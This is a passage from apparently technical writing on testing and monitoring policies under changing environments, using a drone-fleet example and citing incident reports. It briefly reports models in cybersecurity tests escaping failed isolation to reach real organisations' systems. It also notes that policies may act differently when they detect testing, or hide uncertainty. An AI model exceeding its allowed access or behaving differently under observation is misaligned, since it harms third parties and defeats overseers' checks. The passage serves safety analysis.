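Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into fictional computer systems. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that they did. In six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. One fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's controls for isolating models from the internet also failed, and that the security alert that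 exposed the problem came after the models had reached outside systems.

If a tester had modelled only the fictional network, no ambiguity set over its states could have included damage to a real company. The test relied on the assumption that there was no path to the internet, which engineers could have checked separately by trying every connection from inside. Anthropic lists such checks among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

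A policy that can distinguish testing from deployment may act differently in each, so the tester has to define the policy's behaviour as a function of the whole history, including any cues that differ between the two.

### Stating where the policy may operate

An operator can avoid some changes by limiting the policy to a stated operating domain. The drone might fly only above 3°C, in winds below 10 metres per second, and with no more than 20 drones in the district. The test then has to cover only those conditions.

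During training, Curcio and colleagues verify and enlarge a region of starting states, and they propose its final size as a measure of readiness for deployment. Their guarantee does not cover flights longer than the simulated runs or winds stronger than the simulated disturbances.

The limits must also hold in practice. Suppose a share ε of trips leaves the domain, perhaps because a forecast was wrong, and nothing is known about the drone's performance there. Counting all those trips as crashes gives a bound of

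(1 − ε) × 4.43% + ε.

This stays within 5% only if no more than about one trip in 170 leaves the domain. A forecast that misses freezing weather on one day in fifty would not be good enough. The operator must also be able to measure every condition in the domain. A thermometer can detect cold weather, but the drone has no instrument that can detect whether crows have learned to attack it.

### Checking whether the set still fits

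The simplest way to monitor for changes inside the domain is to count transitions and check whether the counts are consistent with the tested set. That set allows at most a 3% chance of crashing directly from Cruise. At exactly 3%, 44 or more crashes in 1,000 visits would occur less than 1% of the time, so a count of 44 is strong evidence that the true row is no longer in the set. With 100 drones in the district, the count reaches 44 about two times in three, and by then the operator has lost more than 40 drones.

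Comparing the crash count with the original estimate gives an earlier warning. If the chance of a direct crash were still 1%, seven or more crashes in 200 visits would occur less than 1% of the time. With 100 drones, 200 visits produce that many about 80% of the time. A count that high shows that the estimate has become too low, although the true row may still be in the set. Near misses could give an even earlier warning without losing any drones, as long as they rise and fall with crashes.

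More frequent checks bring more false alarms. A weekly check with a 1% false-alarm rate produces at least one false alarm in about 41% of years. A local danger can also be hard to see in an average. If the chance of a direct crash rises to 20% in one of 100 equally busy districts, the fleet-wide average rises only from 1% to 1.19%.

Rare events may go unnoticed for months even when they are recorded. The earliest incidents at Anthropic date from April 2026, but the company found them only in July, when it reviewed its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. Reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have given about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six runs.

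Delgrange proposes recalculating the safety margin as the world model changes. If the margin falls below a threshold, the system collects more data or rejects risky updates to the policy. In a warehouse, for example, a change in traffic could trigger this response before a collision. The calculation reflects only changes that have already appeared in the data.

### Relearning the intervals

Once a monitor has detected a change, the tester needs a new set. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, update probability intervals continually. Each interval has a strength n, which is roughly the number of observations it represents. If a transition occurs k times in N new visits, each limit becomes

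(n × old limit + k) / (n + N).

When the new frequencies fall outside the old intervals, which Suilen and colleagues call a prior-data conflict, the method uses a smaller n so that the new data count for more. These conflicts can also serve as a rough monitor for change, but they often happen by chance in small samples. One crash in 20 visits is a frequency of 5%, well above the drone's upper limit of 1.37%, but 18% of 20-visit samples would include at least one crash even if nothing had changed.

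For environments that may change suddenly, they also cap n to limit how much old data can outweigh new data. They tested this on a chain of 30 states, where one action moves forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns to the start, and another has these probabilities reversed. They swapped the probabilities after between 100 and 100,000 trajectories, so the best action became the worst. Of the three methods compared, only theirs found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. They left out intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality because those assume a fixed distribution.

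The learner also had to keep trying actions that looked inferior, or it might not have detected that they had improved. A wrong action in the chain only wastes time, but a damaged drone that tries flying on may crash. The method also assumes that the tester knows which transitions are possible.

Before the drone's release, the formula gives an interval of 0.73% to 1.37% for the probability of a direct crash from Cruise, based on 6,850 visits. The fleet then grows to 100 drones, and 46 of the next 1,000 visits end in a crash, a rate of 4.6%, which is well above the interval's upper limit.

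| How the tester updates the interval | New interval |
|---|---|
| Keep the full strength of 6,850 | 1.22% to 1.78% |
| Limit the strength to 100 | 4.25% to 4.31% |
| Discard the old data and use the Wilson formula | 3.1% to 6.7% |

The true value is 4.6%, and only the last interval contains it. Limiting the strength moves the interval close to the new value but leaves it far too narrow for 1,000 visits. Schnitzer and colleagues note that intervals learned this way are not guaranteed to contain the true model, although they have worked well in experiments. They are useful for keeping a policy up to date, but a tester who needs a stated confidence level should start again with data from after the change, which is possible only if the environment stays unchanged long enough to collect them.

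### Releasing in stages

An operator can learn how the environment responds before exposing the whole fleet to it. Suppose the operator expands from 10 drones to 30 and records another 6,850 visits to Cruise, losing about 123 drones to direct crashes. The estimated chance of a direct crash rises from 1.0% to 1.8%. Extrapolating linearly from the two estimates gives 4.6% for 100 drones, with a range of about 3.0% to 6.2% from sampling error alone. With the other probabilities at their nominal values, the drone fails its requirement above 3.7%, so the operator should not expand directly to 100. For 50 drones, the prediction is 2.6% and the upper end of the range is 3.3%, so that expansion is defensible. The operator then rebuilds the set from the new records and repeats the test.

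Each stage has to last long enough for the environment to respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou et al., 2024) models environments that depend on both the current policy and their own previous dynamics. Suppose the district closes a fifth of the remaining gap to its new crash probability each week. One week after the expansion to 30 drones, the chance of a direct crash is only 1.16%, and a straight line from there predicts 1.7% with 100 drones. After ten weeks with 30 drones, the chance is already 1.71%, close to its final value of 1.8%.

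Rank and colleagues recommend their retraining algorithm that combines samples from several deployments when the environment's response depends strongly on the past. A tester can also use several deployments to estimate how quickly the environment is adjusting. Pooling all the records as if they came from one fixed model would hide the trend.

Staged release works poorly when the environment reacts suddenly. If a rival operator's drones yield to the fleet until it reaches 40 drones and then stop yielding, extrapolating from the results for 10 and 30 drones will not predict the change. Expanding the fleet in smaller steps limits how many drones are exposed when the rival's behavior changes.

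Updating the policy requires as much care as enlarging the fleet. Delgrange recommends safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only if it beats the old one in every plausible model, as in the paired comparison described earlier. These methods need a lot of data and have mostly worked on problems small enough to list every state in a table. They also compare both policies in the same set of models, so that set has to include how the environment would react to each policy.

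### Handing over control

A policy can also ask for help, or switch to a cautious fallback, when its situation looks unfamiliar. Plaut argues that training cannot prepare a system for every such situation. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on empty counters cannot know whether breaking a vase matters. Constant supervision would require too many people, and they may respond too slowly to check each action. Plaut therefore wants systems to recognise when they need help and act cautiously until it arrives, such as by doing nothing.

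Doing nothing is safe for a coffee robot but not for a drone in the air, which needs a fallback such as an emergency landing. The tester should include the fallback in the model, along with its failure probability and start-up time. The approach also requires the policy to ask for help when it is uncertain. Plaut accepts that a misaligned system might hide its uncertainty, and does not offer the approach as a way to catch such systems after deployment. In the CoinRun game described earlier, even the best rules for asking had only moderate success.

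The fallback also helps only if the drone enters a state that triggers it before crashing. If the fallback landed every damaged drone safely, the crash probability per trip with 100 drones in the district would fall from 6.0% to 4.6%. The remaining crashes happen directly from Cruise. Monitoring can reduce later crashes of this kind if the operator grounds the fleet or changes its routes, but it cannot prevent the first ones. The operator therefore has to make these crashes unlikely before release, through the drone's design and limits on where and how many drones fly.
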